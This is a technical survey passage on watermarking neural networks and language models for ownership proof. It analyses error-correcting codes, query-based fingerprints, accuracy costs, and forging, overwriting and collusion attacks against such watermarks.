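Block and colleagues conclude that marking causes essentially no loss. The maths scores support this only roughly, because their standard errors are 1.0 to 1.4 points. The way the settings were chosen also favours this conclusion. Block and colleagues tried many layers and strengths, discarded those that significantly lowered the score on the maths test or a language test, and then reported results on the same two tests. They did not use perplexity to choose the settings, and its rise (calculated here from the average prediction error on news text) is noticeable for Llama.

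Their wider search shows how much the location of the noise matters. Maths scores fell as the noise variance increased, and in Llama and Mistral the middle layers tolerated the most noise. Marking the output layer either left the watermark nearly undetectable or did unacceptable damage. Restricting the noise to the less important directions of a matrix allowed a higher variance for the same accuracy, but made the watermark easier to remove by editing the text.

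An identifier that the owner reads from the weights could be much weaker than the noise Block and colleagues used, which had to be detectable in short texts. In Llama, they changed each of 58 million weights by about 0.017. If an owner with the original weights wrote the two BCH blocks into the same matrix at a hundredth of that strength, then by the formula the identifier would survive undirected drift of about 0.046 per weight, more than 250 times the change made to embed it. The rise in loss would be about 10,000 times smaller than with the full-strength noise. Accuracy should therefore not be the main constraint for a 128-bit identifier in a large model.

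A longer identifier can reduce the model's accuracy when the watermark has little room. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, put the identifier into the signals passing through a middle layer, using only 8 to 64 directions that matter to the model and change little under compression. The watermark raised perplexity by 0.37 to 0.89 in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and from 59.5 to 77.3 in a fifth. Perplexity stayed nearly constant for identifiers of up to 16 bits, but rose above 150 at 32 and 64 bits.

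Redundancy uses up much of the watermark's limited capacity. The Hamming code from the first chapter turns four bits into seven, so a 16-bit identifier needs 28 positions. If the limit applies to codeword bits, only two Hamming codewords would fit, and the identifier would shrink to eight bits. Ding and colleagues compared identifiers with and without this code and report that it removed the last errors at eight bits. But at four bits, the share of correct bits fell from 100% without the code to 0% with it. Random errors would leave about half of the bits correct, so 0% suggests a fault in the decoding procedure, which makes the comparison weak evidence for the code.

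Watermarks in a model's text affect accuracy differently from weight watermarks, because they work by changing what the model writes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce watermarked text by itself. Perplexity rose by 0.9 to 1.9, and scores on three benchmarks stayed within about two points of the original. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found that OpenStamp caused little loss of accuracy on benchmarks. A weight watermark doesn't have to affect the model's answers at all, so its effect could be smaller than these figures.

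### Leaving the network unchanged

The owner's loss is exactly zero if the owner writes nothing into the network. In 2025, Mori and Kawamura, in *Robustness evaluation against fine-tuning in associative watermarking method for CNN*, proposed storing the link between a network and its identifier in a separate memory. They take 144 numbers from the weights of an early layer and turn each into +1 or −1, depending on whether it is above or below the median. This string, η, serves as the network's fingerprint. The owner chooses a 500-bit identifier ξ for each network, also written in +1 and −1, and stores all the pairs in one matrix:

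J = (1/500) Σ ξηᵀ

To identify a suspect copy, the owner computes its fingerprint y, multiplies it by J and takes the sign of each entry. Each stored identifier contributes to the result in proportion to how well its fingerprint matches y. An exact match has a weight of 144, while an unrelated fingerprint typically has a weight of about 10, positive or negative.

Mori and Kawamura stored eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100 with four different learning rates. Fine-tuning changed some bits of every fingerprint, but they still recovered all 500 bits of every identifier, so a second memory for correcting remaining errors was not needed. Fingerprints of 128 bits or more were enough for recovery, and the length of the identifier made little difference.

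This is because the copy supplies very little of the identifier. The fingerprint only has to select one of eight entries, which takes three bits of information, and the memory supplies the rest. Even with a tenth of its bits wrong, the fingerprint still has a weight of 115, so it easily outweighs the seven other networks, whose combined weight is typically at most about 70. The memory could return a 5,000-bit identifier just as reliably.

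The owner loses the properties that make a watermark useful as evidence. Identical copies have identical fingerprints, so the owner can't give each customer's copy its own serial number to trace a leak. Anyone who obtains the network can also compute its fingerprint and register a different identifier for it. Mori and Kawamura suggest having an independent authority timestamp the memory. The timestamp would prove that the owner had registered the network by a certain date, but not that nobody else had it earlier. They report no tests on unrelated networks, for which the matrix would still return 500 bits.

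### The owner's loss and the attacker's loss

"Loss of accuracy" can mean the owner's loss, from embedding the watermark in the network, or the attacker's loss, from trying to erase it from a copy of the marked network. A good watermark has a small owner's loss and a large attacker's loss, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The reported results that TATTOOED and constant weight codes hardly change accuracy concern only the owner's loss. The theorem of Christ and colleagues addresses only the attacker's side, and it measures distance instead of accuracy.

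The table separates the two for three of the watermarks above. The first two rows give test error, the next two Wang's image quality score, and the last two perplexity. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Watermark and later change | Unmarked | Marked | After the change | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dither modulation, 256 bits: 30% of the layer pruned at random | 8.73% | 8.20% | 8.87% | intact |
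| Dither modulation, 256 bits: 70% pruned at random | 8.73% | 8.20% | 25.95% | 6.6% of bits wrong |
| Image generator, 32 bits: fine-tuning | 1.000 | 1.006 | 0.967 | 29% of bits wrong |
| Image generator, 32 bits: subtracting the signal | 1.000 | 1.006 | 1.007 | 52% of bits wrong |
| Ding and colleagues, Llama-2-7B: fine-tuning | 5.30 | 5.91 | 5.58 | 12.5% of bits wrong |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B: fine-tuning | 6.35 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 12.5% of bits wrong |

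Only heavy pruning has the effect owners hope for. At 70% pruning, the attacker has ruined the classifier but flipped only 17 of the 256 watermark bits. BCH(255,131) corrects up to 18 errors, so it could have corrected these if the owner had used it. Li, Tondi and Barni write that at 30% pruning the error is already much higher than the unmarked network's, but their figures show a difference of only 0.14 points. Compared with the marked network before pruning, the error rises by 0.67 points, because that network started with a lower error than the unmarked one.

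In the other four rows, the attacker either loses almost nothing or gains. Wang fine-tuned the image generator on ordinary images for 1,000 steps, which destroyed the identifier and improved the pictures. Subtracting the signal required no key, because the way it varies over time is public and anyone can estimate it from the model's velocities.

In all five language models that Ding and colleagues tested, fine-tuning recovered part of the performance the owner had lost by marking the model. Marking raised Llama-2's perplexity by 0.61, for example, and fine-tuning then lowered it by 0.33. Ding and colleagues measure each attack's effect relative to the marked model. That is the right baseline for the attacker's loss, but a reader who takes those small or negative numbers as the loss caused by the watermark would badly underestimate it.

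Increasing the embedding strength raises the owner's loss, which leaves more for further training to correct, so it does not make erasure more damaging. WaterMAS was designed to raise the attacker's loss instead, but in some networks the owner's loss also rose.

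## Coded identifiers read through queries

When an owner can see only a suspect network's outputs, the codeword has to be encoded in them. The network is trained to respond to secret inputs with specific outputs, each representing one or more bits. Reordering or scaling the neurons doesn't affect the codeword because the outputs stay the same, but fine-tuning can change an output and lose the bits it carries.

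The failure formula still applies, with p as the share of bits read incorrectly after such changes. Each redundant bit usually needs another secret input and another trained answer, rather than weakening the signal of the other bits.

### A signature spelled by an image classifier

An early scheme of this kind for identifiers of many bits is that of Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*. The owner of an image classifier proceeds as follows:

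1. Divide the classes into two groups according to the output scores that the network typically gives them. Any answer from one group reads as 0, and any answer from the other reads as 1.
2. For a 0, take an image from a class in group 0 and alter its pixels until the network mistakes it for a class in group 1. For a 1, do the reverse. Make ten times as many images as the signature has bits.
3. Train the network for 15 more epochs on ordinary images and the altered ones, with an extra loss term that penalises answers from the wrong group.
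4. Keep the altered images that the marked network now gets right but that the unmarked network and three fine-tuned versions of it get wrong. Choose from these to spell the signature.

Suppose the classes are the ten digits, with 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in group 0 and the rest in group 1. If the network classifies four secret images as 3, 7, 1 and 8, the owner reads 0110. If fine-tuning changes the first prediction from 3 to 5, the first bit stays 0, but a change from 3 to 7 flips it to 1.

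Chen and colleagues tested signatures of 20, 30 and 50 bits on three classifiers. Watermarking changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The 50-bit signature had no wrong bits after 100 more epochs of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or after 20 on ImageNet. With brief retraining after pruning, it tolerated the removal of 95% of the weights on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. Pruning that caused many bit errors also greatly reduced accuracy.

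The fine-tuning test was mild because it used the original training data. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) found that training on the original data can restore a query-only watermark that fine-tuning has weakened, even when the secret inputs are left out. It also cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can remove most such watermarks. *SEW* (2026) describes current schemes as not robust enough. Some newer results are better. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) gives each user's copy its own signature of up to 28 bits and reports that over 99% of the bits were correct after full fine-tuning.

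### Why a code would not have helped BlackMarks

*BlackMarks* uses no error correction. The owner can claim the network only if every bit matches, and Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat the proof by changing one bit. An error-correcting code would remove that weakness but make false matches more likely. Their fine-tuning tests produced no bit errors for a code to correct.

They also queried six unmarked networks for each dataset. The table shows how many bits the closest of the six got wrong.

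| Signature length | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 bits | 1 | unclear | 3 |
| 50 bits | 4 | 7 | 1 |

(The published error rates for 30 bits on CIFAR-10 include 0.05, which would be one and a half bits.)

The right answer to each secret image is the class that the image came from, so any accurate classifier that the altered pixels don't fool will also produce the signature. An unmarked network's answers are therefore not random. If they were, the chance of missing at most one bit in 50 would be about 1 in 20 trillion. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks with a different architecture came closest to matching the signature, probably because the alterations had been designed for the owner's architecture. The filter in step 4 could not prevent such matches, since it compared the marked network only with versions of the same original.

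With a code that corrects a single error, the owner would have recovered the full signature from an unmarked ImageNet classifier. The owner would have to change the secret inputs before a code was safe to use. For example, if the owner trained the network to answer from the wrong group for half of the images, an unrelated classifier should get about half of the bits wrong.

### With and without a BCH code

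*HMARK* compares runs with and without a code, but it does not test a copied network. The owner hides an identifier in a set of images, someone else fine-tunes an image generator on them, and the owner tries to read the identifier from the generator's output. Fine-tuning therefore writes the signal into the model instead of damaging it. In one series of tests, the share of correct bits rose from 61% after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning to 87% after 9,000. These results are evidence about how codes cope with errors that arise during fine-tuning, but only indirect evidence about watermarks that must survive it.

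The results below are for 9,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Encoding | Identifier bits | Embedded bits | Identifier bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 87.4% |
| BCH(31,8) | 8 | 31 | 91.1% |
| None | 16 | 16 | 78.9% |
| BCH(31,16) | 16 | 31 | 93.0% |
| None | 32 | 32 | 68.5% |

Both codes helped, but the 16-bit code did better even though it corrects three errors and the 8-bit code presumably corrects five, so error correction alone does not explain the size of the improvements. The figure of five assumes that the 8-bit code is the 11-bit BCH code of length 31 with three bits unused, since no BCH code of that length has exactly eight identifier bits.

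The last row is also hard to reconcile with the coded runs. If the 31 embedded bits had been as unreliable as the 32 uncoded ones, each image would have had about ten errors, and the 16-bit code would have decoded fewer than 1 image in 200. The raw error rate in the coded runs must have been much lower, though *HMARK* does not report it. It may have been lower because the neural network that reads the images was trained on codewords, so it could learn how their bits depend on one another and do part of the decoding itself.

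Some of the uncoded results suggest that the errors were the same from image to image. The 8-bit accuracy levelled off near 87.5%, or seven bits out of eight, and remained there after 30,000 steps. The 32-bit accuracy was close to 22 bits out of 32 with two fine-tuning methods. If the same bit is wrong in every image, a code can correct it, but looking at more images won't.

### Asking more questions

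Owners can get redundancy without a code by repeating a query. Unlike repeating a bit in the weights, this doesn't change the network. If a language model picks its words partly at random and answers a secret question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 replies is right about 98% of the time.

The vote works only while the right answer remains the more likely one. If fine-tuning lowers its share of replies to 40%, the same vote is wrong 98% of the time. If the model always picks its most likely word, the replies are identical and asking again adds no information. Repeated queries can correct errors caused by randomness in the replies, but a code is still needed for bits the network has lost.

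Another option is to add up weak evidence from many different replies, as the text detector of Christ and colleagues does. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained language models to favour a secret set of "green" tokens, but only when they answer in French. The set changes with the preceding tokens. To test a suspect model, the owner sends 1,000 French queries, joins the replies and measures how far the share of green tokens exceeds its normal value γ:

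z = (share − γ)/√(γ(1 − γ)/T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the formula omits a small correction to the variance. Suppose γ is one half and the share after fine-tuning is only 51%. For a single reply of 200 tokens, z is 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. For 1,000 such replies taken together, z is 8.9, which chance practically never produces.

The fingerprint was detected in every test on three models with up to 8 billion weights, each subjected to 25 ordinary changes and five attacks aimed at this method. One attack, fine-tuning on French conversations, weakened the signal in each reply, but it could still be detected across 1,000 replies. Scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three points. At GPT-5 prices, the queries would cost about 20 cents.

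Two older methods that rely on fixed answers to fixed queries did much worse. Each was reliably detected in only one of 18 fine-tuning tests, and neither survived 50% pruning in any model. One used 1,024 queries, so the number of queries does not explain the difference.

This test shows only whether the fingerprint is present, not whose copy it is. An owner could add a short serial number by training each recipient's copy with a different secret set and testing a leaked model against every set. With 1,000 recipients, z would have to exceed about 4.3 instead of 2.3 to keep the chance of any false match at 1%. Each secret set would act as a very long codeword, and testing them all would amount to decoding. That is practical for thousands of recipients, but not for the 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit identifier.

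### Lost answers as erasures

Fixed answers can survive fine-tuning. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that language models kept 94% to 100% of theirs. An error-correcting code could correct losses of this size, especially if the owner can tell which answers are missing.

In *BlackMarks*, every possible answer reads as 0 or 1, so a lost bit can only appear as a flip. A language model has many more possible answers, so if the owner trains it to give one unusual reply for a 0 and another for a 1, an ordinary reply shows that the bit has been erased. If each answer has an independent 6% chance of being lost, 64 uncoded bits all survive only 1.9% of the time. The BCH(127,64) code can fill in up to 20 erasures, so it would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the owner would need 127 secret queries instead of 64.

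### Codes for language models since 2025

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a query-only method that uses a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code. A trusted authority uses a secret key to turn a short text into an unreadable query, and the owner trains the model to answer that query with the text's codeword. A judge later sends the query to a suspect model, decodes the answer and checks how closely the result resembles the original text.

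The method worked every time after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset, but so did an older method without an error-correcting code, so this test shows no benefit from coding. The older method is one of the two that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. Using different models and settings, they detected it in at most 20% of attempts after fine-tuning on the same data. Success after fine-tuning on Alpaca is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the models and settings used.

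The code did help when Xiong and colleagues edited the model's answers, as the operator of a stolen model might. They prove that the judge recovers the exact text if the edits change no more symbols than the code can correct. They count a deleted word as one such change, which is wrong for an ordinary Reed–Solomon decoder. Deleting the first symbol of 7 2 9 4 5 leaves 2 9 4 5, with every remaining symbol in the wrong position, so the guarantee covers substitutions but not deletions. *RMCW* (2026) uses Reed–Muller codes to withstand deletions, but it marks generated text rather than a copied network.

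The judge also knows the original text in advance, and could count how many symbols of the answer match the expected codeword. Decoding is necessary when the reader doesn't know which identifier to expect, for example when tracing a leak to one of many recipients.

A code would be more useful for the watermark that Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEAL*, which carries identifiers of up to 1,024 bits. For each bit, they choose a fact the model knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They edit the weights so that the model's internal representation of "Paris" points in one of two secret directions, one for 0 and one for 1, while the model still answers "France".

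The edit slightly shifts the scores that the model gives to other possible next words, and the owner reads the bit from these shifts. This requires the service to return scores as well as text, which its operator can refuse to do. To correct for fine-tuning, the owner compares the scores on a separate set of facts before and after release, much as TATTOOED uses known bits to estimate noise. In one Llama model, this correction reduced the number of wrong bits from ten out of 64 to one.

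After fine-tuning, an average of 1.21% of the bits were still wrong. Dai and colleagues nevertheless require an exact match before an owner claims a model. If the errors are independent, a 64-bit identifier would pass that test only 46% of the time. Heavier fine-tuning could cause more errors, since by default the simulated attacker targeted only six of the model's layers.

They suggest a code that turns 64 bits into 128, but do not test it. By the failure formula, BCH(127,64) would fail less than once in a million attempts at this error rate. The highest error rate in their tests was 4.1%, which came from merging the marked model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and the code would still succeed about 98% of the time at that rate. The longer codeword should not make each bit less reliable, because they found one wrong bit at each of 64, 256 and 512 bits. It would reduce accuracy somewhat,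 since the average change in benchmark scores was 2.2 points with 64 embedded bits and 3.2 with 128.

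## What a decoded identifier proves about a copy

Even after an owner decodes an identifier from a suspect network, the match could be a coincidence, or someone else could claim the same network with a different identifier. An error-correcting code makes coincidental matches more likely because damaged codewords can also count as matches. It doesn't help settle a rival claim, since the rival can use a code too.

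### How often random bits decode

BCH(127,64) corrects up to ten errors. If the network is unrelated to the owner's and the owner chose the key without looking at it, all 2¹²⁷ possible strings are about equally likely. The decoder returns one particular identifier for its codeword and for every string that differs from that codeword in at most ten positions. The number of such strings is

V = Σ_{i≤10} C(127,i) ≈ 2.28 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2^47.7

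The probability of a false match with that identifier is therefore V/2¹²⁷, or about 2⁻⁷⁹. Without error correction it would be 2⁻¹²⁷. Tolerating ten errors makes a false match about 228 trillion times as likely, but still extremely unlikely.

The code has 2⁶⁴ codewords, and no string is within ten positions of more than one of them. Random bits are therefore 2⁶⁴ times as likely to decode to some identifier as to a particular one, which gives a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 40,000.

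The applicable figure depends on what the owner fixed before the test. An owner who registered one identifier in advance can use 2⁻⁷⁹, and one who registered a million serial numbers can use 2⁻⁵⁹. An owner who accepts any decoded identifier can use only the 1 in 40,000 figure, and could get a "match" by trying 40,000 keys or layers. The owner should therefore fix the identifier, the key and the location of the watermark before the test.

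More redundancy also makes a false match less likely. With BCH(511,130), which corrects 55 errors, random bits decode to some identifier with a probability of about 2⁻¹³³. Known bits in the identifier have a similar effect. The code that Brown and colleagues used on a language model would decode about one random string in 10,000, but 319 of the identifier's 447 bits were zeros, and a false match would have to reproduce those too.

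These figures hold only if the bits decoded from an unrelated network are random. In the *BlackMarks* experiments, one unmarked classifier matched 49 of the 50 signature bits.

### Accepting a share of matching bits

An owner who knows which string to expect can skip decoding and count the wrong bits. Accepting up to ten wrong bits out of 127 gives the same false-match probability as before, 2⁻⁷⁹. But the owner can accept more than ten, because the test doesn't have to distinguish the expected string from other codewords. With a limit of 24 wrong bits, the probability is still below one in two trillion.

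*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* uses this kind of test. It requires at least 227 of 256 bits to match (a threshold of 88.29%), which keeps the probability of a false match below 2⁻¹²⁸. The test tolerates 29 wrong bits, while BCH(255,131), a code of almost the same length, corrects only 18.

*PK-PoMLO* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026) accepts a watermark if up to 20% of its 128 bits are wrong, a match that random bits achieve about once in a trillion attempts. The scheme can tolerate these errors even though the watermark comes from a digital signature, because the whole signature is on a public blockchain and the network holds only a 128-bit string to compare with that record.

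Without such a record, the copy itself has to supply the whole signature.

### A signature inside the network

The owner makes a digital signature by combining a message with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key could have made it. Since one wrong bit makes the check fail, a 512-bit signature stored without an error-correcting code would pass only 0.6% of the time at a raw bit error rate of 1%.

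A design from 2025 therefore puts the signature through a Reed–Solomon code first:

1. The owner signs a message and gets a 64-byte signature.
2. The code adds 32 check bytes, for a total of 96 bytes or 768 bits.
3. The owner trains the network so that its average internal responses to secret inputs carry these bits, divided among the classes it recognises.
4. In a dispute, the claimant gives a judge the extraction key. The judge extracts and decodes the signature and checks it with the public key.
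5. The judge sends the claimant a new random message to sign.

The last step guards against replay. Once the owner has shown the signature to a judge, others may copy it, but they cannot sign a new message without the secret key. The signature also helps with the 1-in-40,000 chance of accidental decoding, because a string that decodes by accident will almost never be a valid signature.

The code can repair 16 wrong bytes, however many bits are wrong in each. If bit flips are independent, it recovers the signature 99% of the time at a raw error rate of about 1.2%. A BCH code with the same redundancy would reach the same recovery rate at about 2% raw error. Reed–Solomon codes are better when errors come in bursts.

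In tests on image classifiers, the error rate after decoding was zero in every reported case, whether the attack was pruning at rates from 10% to over 90%, up to 200 epochs of further training on similar data, or overwriting with a second watermark. Even without an attack, exact recovery was limited to 154 bits per class in a small digit classifier and 128 in a small CIFAR-10 network, while two much larger networks could carry all 768 bits in a single class.

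The published description gives a signature size of 512 bits, which is puzzling because signatures on the elliptic curve it specifies, BLS12-381, normally take 384 or 768 bits. If the real signature had 768 bits, it would have filled all 96 bytes and left no room for check bytes.

### Codewords that look random

Anyone who knows which positions an LDPC code groups together can recognise its codewords. A pseudorandom code hides this structure. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, define one as an error-correcting code for which nobody without the decoding key can efficiently tell codewords from random strings, even after seeing many codewords.

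Their construction is related to LDPC codes, but the groups are secret. The reader counts how many groups have an even number of ones. In a random string about half do. If a codeword has 20% of its bits wrong, a group of six is even with probability (1 + 0.6⁶)/2, or 52.3%. Over 10,000 groups that is almost five standard deviations above one half, if the groups behave independently. (Secure versions need larger groups as the codeword gets longer.)

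This basic version shows only that a codeword is present. Christ and Gunn combine it with an ordinary code so that it can carry a message. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, they prove that such codes can tolerate any fixed error rate below one half. They designed the codes for marking a language model's text, where one key must produce a new codeword for every answer.

In *Neural Network Model Watermarking Using Quantized Least Significant Bits*, Kumaresam, Raghuraman and Ng propose storing a pseudorandom codeword, derived from the owner's digital signature, in the lowest bit of each quantized weight. They either influence which way a weight is rounded or replace the bit outright. They claim in the abstract that the watermark survives fine-tuning and partial retraining, but they cite no test there.

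The claim is doubtful because fine-tuning can flip many of the lowest bits. Suppose that 8-bit weights follow a normal distribution and the highest of the 127 positive levels represents four standard deviations. One step is then about 3% of a standard deviation. If fine-tuning moves a typical weight by half a step, rounding the weights again flips 31% of the lowest bits. If it moves a typical weight by a full step, 49.5% flip, which leaves almost nothing to decode. The spread watermarks described earlier can survive drift many times larger.

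An attacker can raise the error rate to one half without fine-tuning, by replacing the lowest bit of every weight with a random one. This changes each weight by at most one step, which should hardly affect an 8-bit network. Hiding where the codeword is doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can overwrite all the lowest bits without knowing which ones carry it.

It is also unclear what pseudorandomness adds here. A network with one identifier contains one codeword, and the secret inversions in Lipton's method already make that codeword look random. Pseudorandom codes are useful when the owner releases many codewords under the same key.

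### Claims made after the fact

A valid signature shows who holds a secret key, but not who trained the network. A thief can also sign a message and connect the signature to a stolen copy in one of two ways. The thief can overwrite, which means adding a second watermark to the weights, or forge, which means finding a key that extracts the thief's identifier from the unchanged weights.

Uchida's watermark is easy to forge. The thief picks a codeword and fills a matrix with random numbers, one row per bit. If a row gives the wrong sign for its bit, the thief reverses every sign in that row. The matrix still looks random, but it extracts the thief's codeword without error. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* confirms the weakness with a slower method, in which the matrix is trained, and every bit of the forged watermark matched.

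*MeMark* (2026) reports the same problem for a watermark in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. A claimant who could choose only the secret input matched 18 of 32 bits, but one who could also choose which internal states to read and which bits to claim matched all 32.

One proposal for settling such disputes is to ask each side for an earlier version of the network. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that only the true owner can produce an unmarked original and a version with a single watermark. A thief who adds a second watermark has no version without the first. Even if the thief fabricates an "original" by subtracting the second watermark from the stolen copy, that version still contains the owner's watermark.

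Producing an original without the thief's identifier is a good answer to overwriting, but not to forging in a scheme like Uchida's. If writing the owner's watermark changed the weights by 5% of their size, a matrix forged on the marked copy would give the same sign on the unmarked original for about 98% of the bits. An error-correcting code would repair the rest. The thief's identifier could then be decoded from the owner's original too, so the owner could not produce a version without it.

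A dated commitment solves this problem. Before releasing the network, the owner publishes a hash of the key and identifier. This short string is easy to compute, but it is practically impossible to find a different key and identifier that produce the same one. In a dispute, the owner reveals both, and anyone can check them against the hash. *MeMark* requires such a commitment for this reason.

Park and colleagues put the owner's signature and public key on a blockchain, which records when they were registered. The record also has to fix the matrix that reads the watermark. Otherwise someone could register a signature today and fit a matrix to another company's network next year. Their prototype takes the watermark's 128 bits from the public key instead of the signature, so anyone who knows the public key can compute the watermark. On a small digit classifier, less than 1% of the bits were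 wrong, but they report no fine-tuning or pruning tests.

A registration date does not help an owner whose network leaks before they commit to a key, because the thief can register first.

### Deriving the watermark from its own key

NeuralMark, the scheme in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, makes forging hard without relying on a date. The owner generates a random key matrix K and computes the watermark b as a 256-bit hash of K. The verifier accepts a claim only if b is the hash of K and enough of the extracted bits match b. A thief who reversed a row of K to correct one bit would change the hash completely and so have a new watermark to match.

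The watermark also determines which weights carry it. The owner writes b repeatedly along the list of weights in a layer and keeps the weights that line up with a 1. Repeating this on the kept weights narrows the selection. With 16 weights, the watermark 1010 keeps positions 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 in the first round, and 1, 5, 9 and 13 in the second. After two rounds, a thief's watermark of 0110 selects positions 3, 6, 11 and 14, none of which the owner uses. The owner then averages the selected weights in groups and embeds b in the averages with Uchida's method.

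Each round keeps about half of the weights, so the four rounds in the image experiments leave about one in sixteen. A second watermark with a different key therefore changes only about one in sixteen of the weights that carry the first.

Yao, Song and Jin, who designed the scheme, tested overwriting by retraining a ResNet-18 classifier from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 while writing a second watermark into the same layer. "Strength" is the weight given to the second watermark in training, relative to the first.

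| Strength | Learning rate | NeuralMark: accuracy | NeuralMark: first watermark's bits correct | Uchida: accuracy | Uchida: first watermark's bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 93.30% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 93.09% | 100% | 92.89% | 53.90% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 92.17% | 73.04% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 91.79% | 62.10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.20% | 50.78% | 79.68% | 47.26% |

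The hashed selection clearly helps. At a strength of 1,000, Uchida's watermark had fallen to chance level while NeuralMark's was intact, and neither network lost much accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.01, 20 of NeuralMark's bits were wrong, few enough to pass the share test but too many for BCH(255,131) to correct.

Between the last two rows, as the learning rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the watermark falls below the required 88.29% and accuracy falls from 92% to 75%. The tests don't show whether the watermark fails before accuracy drops. The thief in these tests also wrote only one new watermark, and writing dozens with different keys would affect most of the layer.

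NeuralMark kept all its bits through 100 epochs of fine-tuning, whether the attacker trained the whole network or only the marked layer and the classifier. In the second case, Uchida's watermark kept only 70% of its bits in the worst test. Marking a network usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, though two networks lost about 1.2 points.

The forging test is less informative. Yao and colleagues tried ten random watermarks on NeuralMark, and about half of the bits matched, as expected for random guesses. The case against forging depends on the hash function, not on this result. The hash function also fixes the argument about earlier versions. If a thief cannot fit a key to existing weights, the thief's watermark should be absent from the owner's version, and the owner can win the dispute by producing that version.

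### Recipients who combine their copies

If an owner uses a scheme such as TATTOOED to give each recipient a different identifier, two recipients can average their weights to cancel the signal wherever their codewords differ. With random-looking 127-bit codewords, the decoder then misreads roughly 32 bits, far more than BCH(127,64) can correct. Identifiers stored in the order of the neurons resist this attack.

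Decoding fails here, but the owner can still identify both colluders by comparing the readings with each registered codeword, provided the list of identifiers was fixed in advance. Each colluder scores about half of what an intact copy would, which is about eight standard deviations above what an innocent recipient would score.

Anti-collusion codes identify a group of colluders directly from the bits that survive when they average their copies. Trappe, Wu and Liu introduced these codes for images and other media in their 2002 paper *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*. If the detector reports a 1 only where every colluder's codeword has a 1, it reports 1100 when copies carrying 1110 and 1101 are averaged. In an anti-collusion code for K colluders, every group of up to K recipients leaves a different pattern of ones.

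In 2018, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, in *DeepMarks*, applied this idea to network weights. Their small example has seven recipients:

| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 1110001 |

(The published version has an extra 1 in the fourth codeword, apparently a misprint.)

The owner writes each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, and embeds these values with a variant of Uchida's method. If recipients 6 and 7 average their copies, the readings are 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Only readings above a threshold of 0.85 count as ones, so the result is 1100000. No other pair shares ones in exactly positions 1 and 2. If three recipients average their copies, at most one position still reads as a one, and several groups could have produced the same result.

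In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used a 31-bit code for 31 recipients and simulated 10,000 collusions for each group size. With up to five colluders, the code's theoretical limit, they identified every colluder and accused nobody else. With larger groups, the share of colluders they identified eventually fell to 19%. The limit of five also held after fine-tuning and after pruning 99% of the weights. Marking did not reduce accuracy.

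Chen and colleagues' description of the embedding cannot be complete. They say they marked the first convolutional layer and averaged its filters, but in their digit classifier that leaves only nine numbers, too few to control 31 separate readings. They must have used another layer or a different average.

The method also depends on how the colluders combine their copies. *Statistically secure anti-collusion code design for median attack robustness for practical fingerprinting* criticises anti-collusion codes as supporting few users and vulnerable to other linear combinations. Supporting more users is mostly a matter of using a longer code. A code of the same family would need about 180 positions to handle five colluders among 1,000 recipients.

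The second problem is more serious. Three recipients A, B and C can add the weights of A and B and subtract those of C. The result still contains the shared network exactly once, so it should work about as well as any of the copies. In the 31-bit code, every codeword has six zeros, and averaging two or more copies produces a word with at least eleven. For most choices of three colluders, this combination produces a word with nine zeros, which matches neither a single recipient nor a group that averaged its copies.

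Scoring each recipient separately would still identify A, B and C. To compute a score, the owner writes the recipient's codeword in +1s and −1s, multiplies each entry by the matching reading, and adds up the products. Every innocent recipient scores 11, while A and B score 31 and C scores −9.
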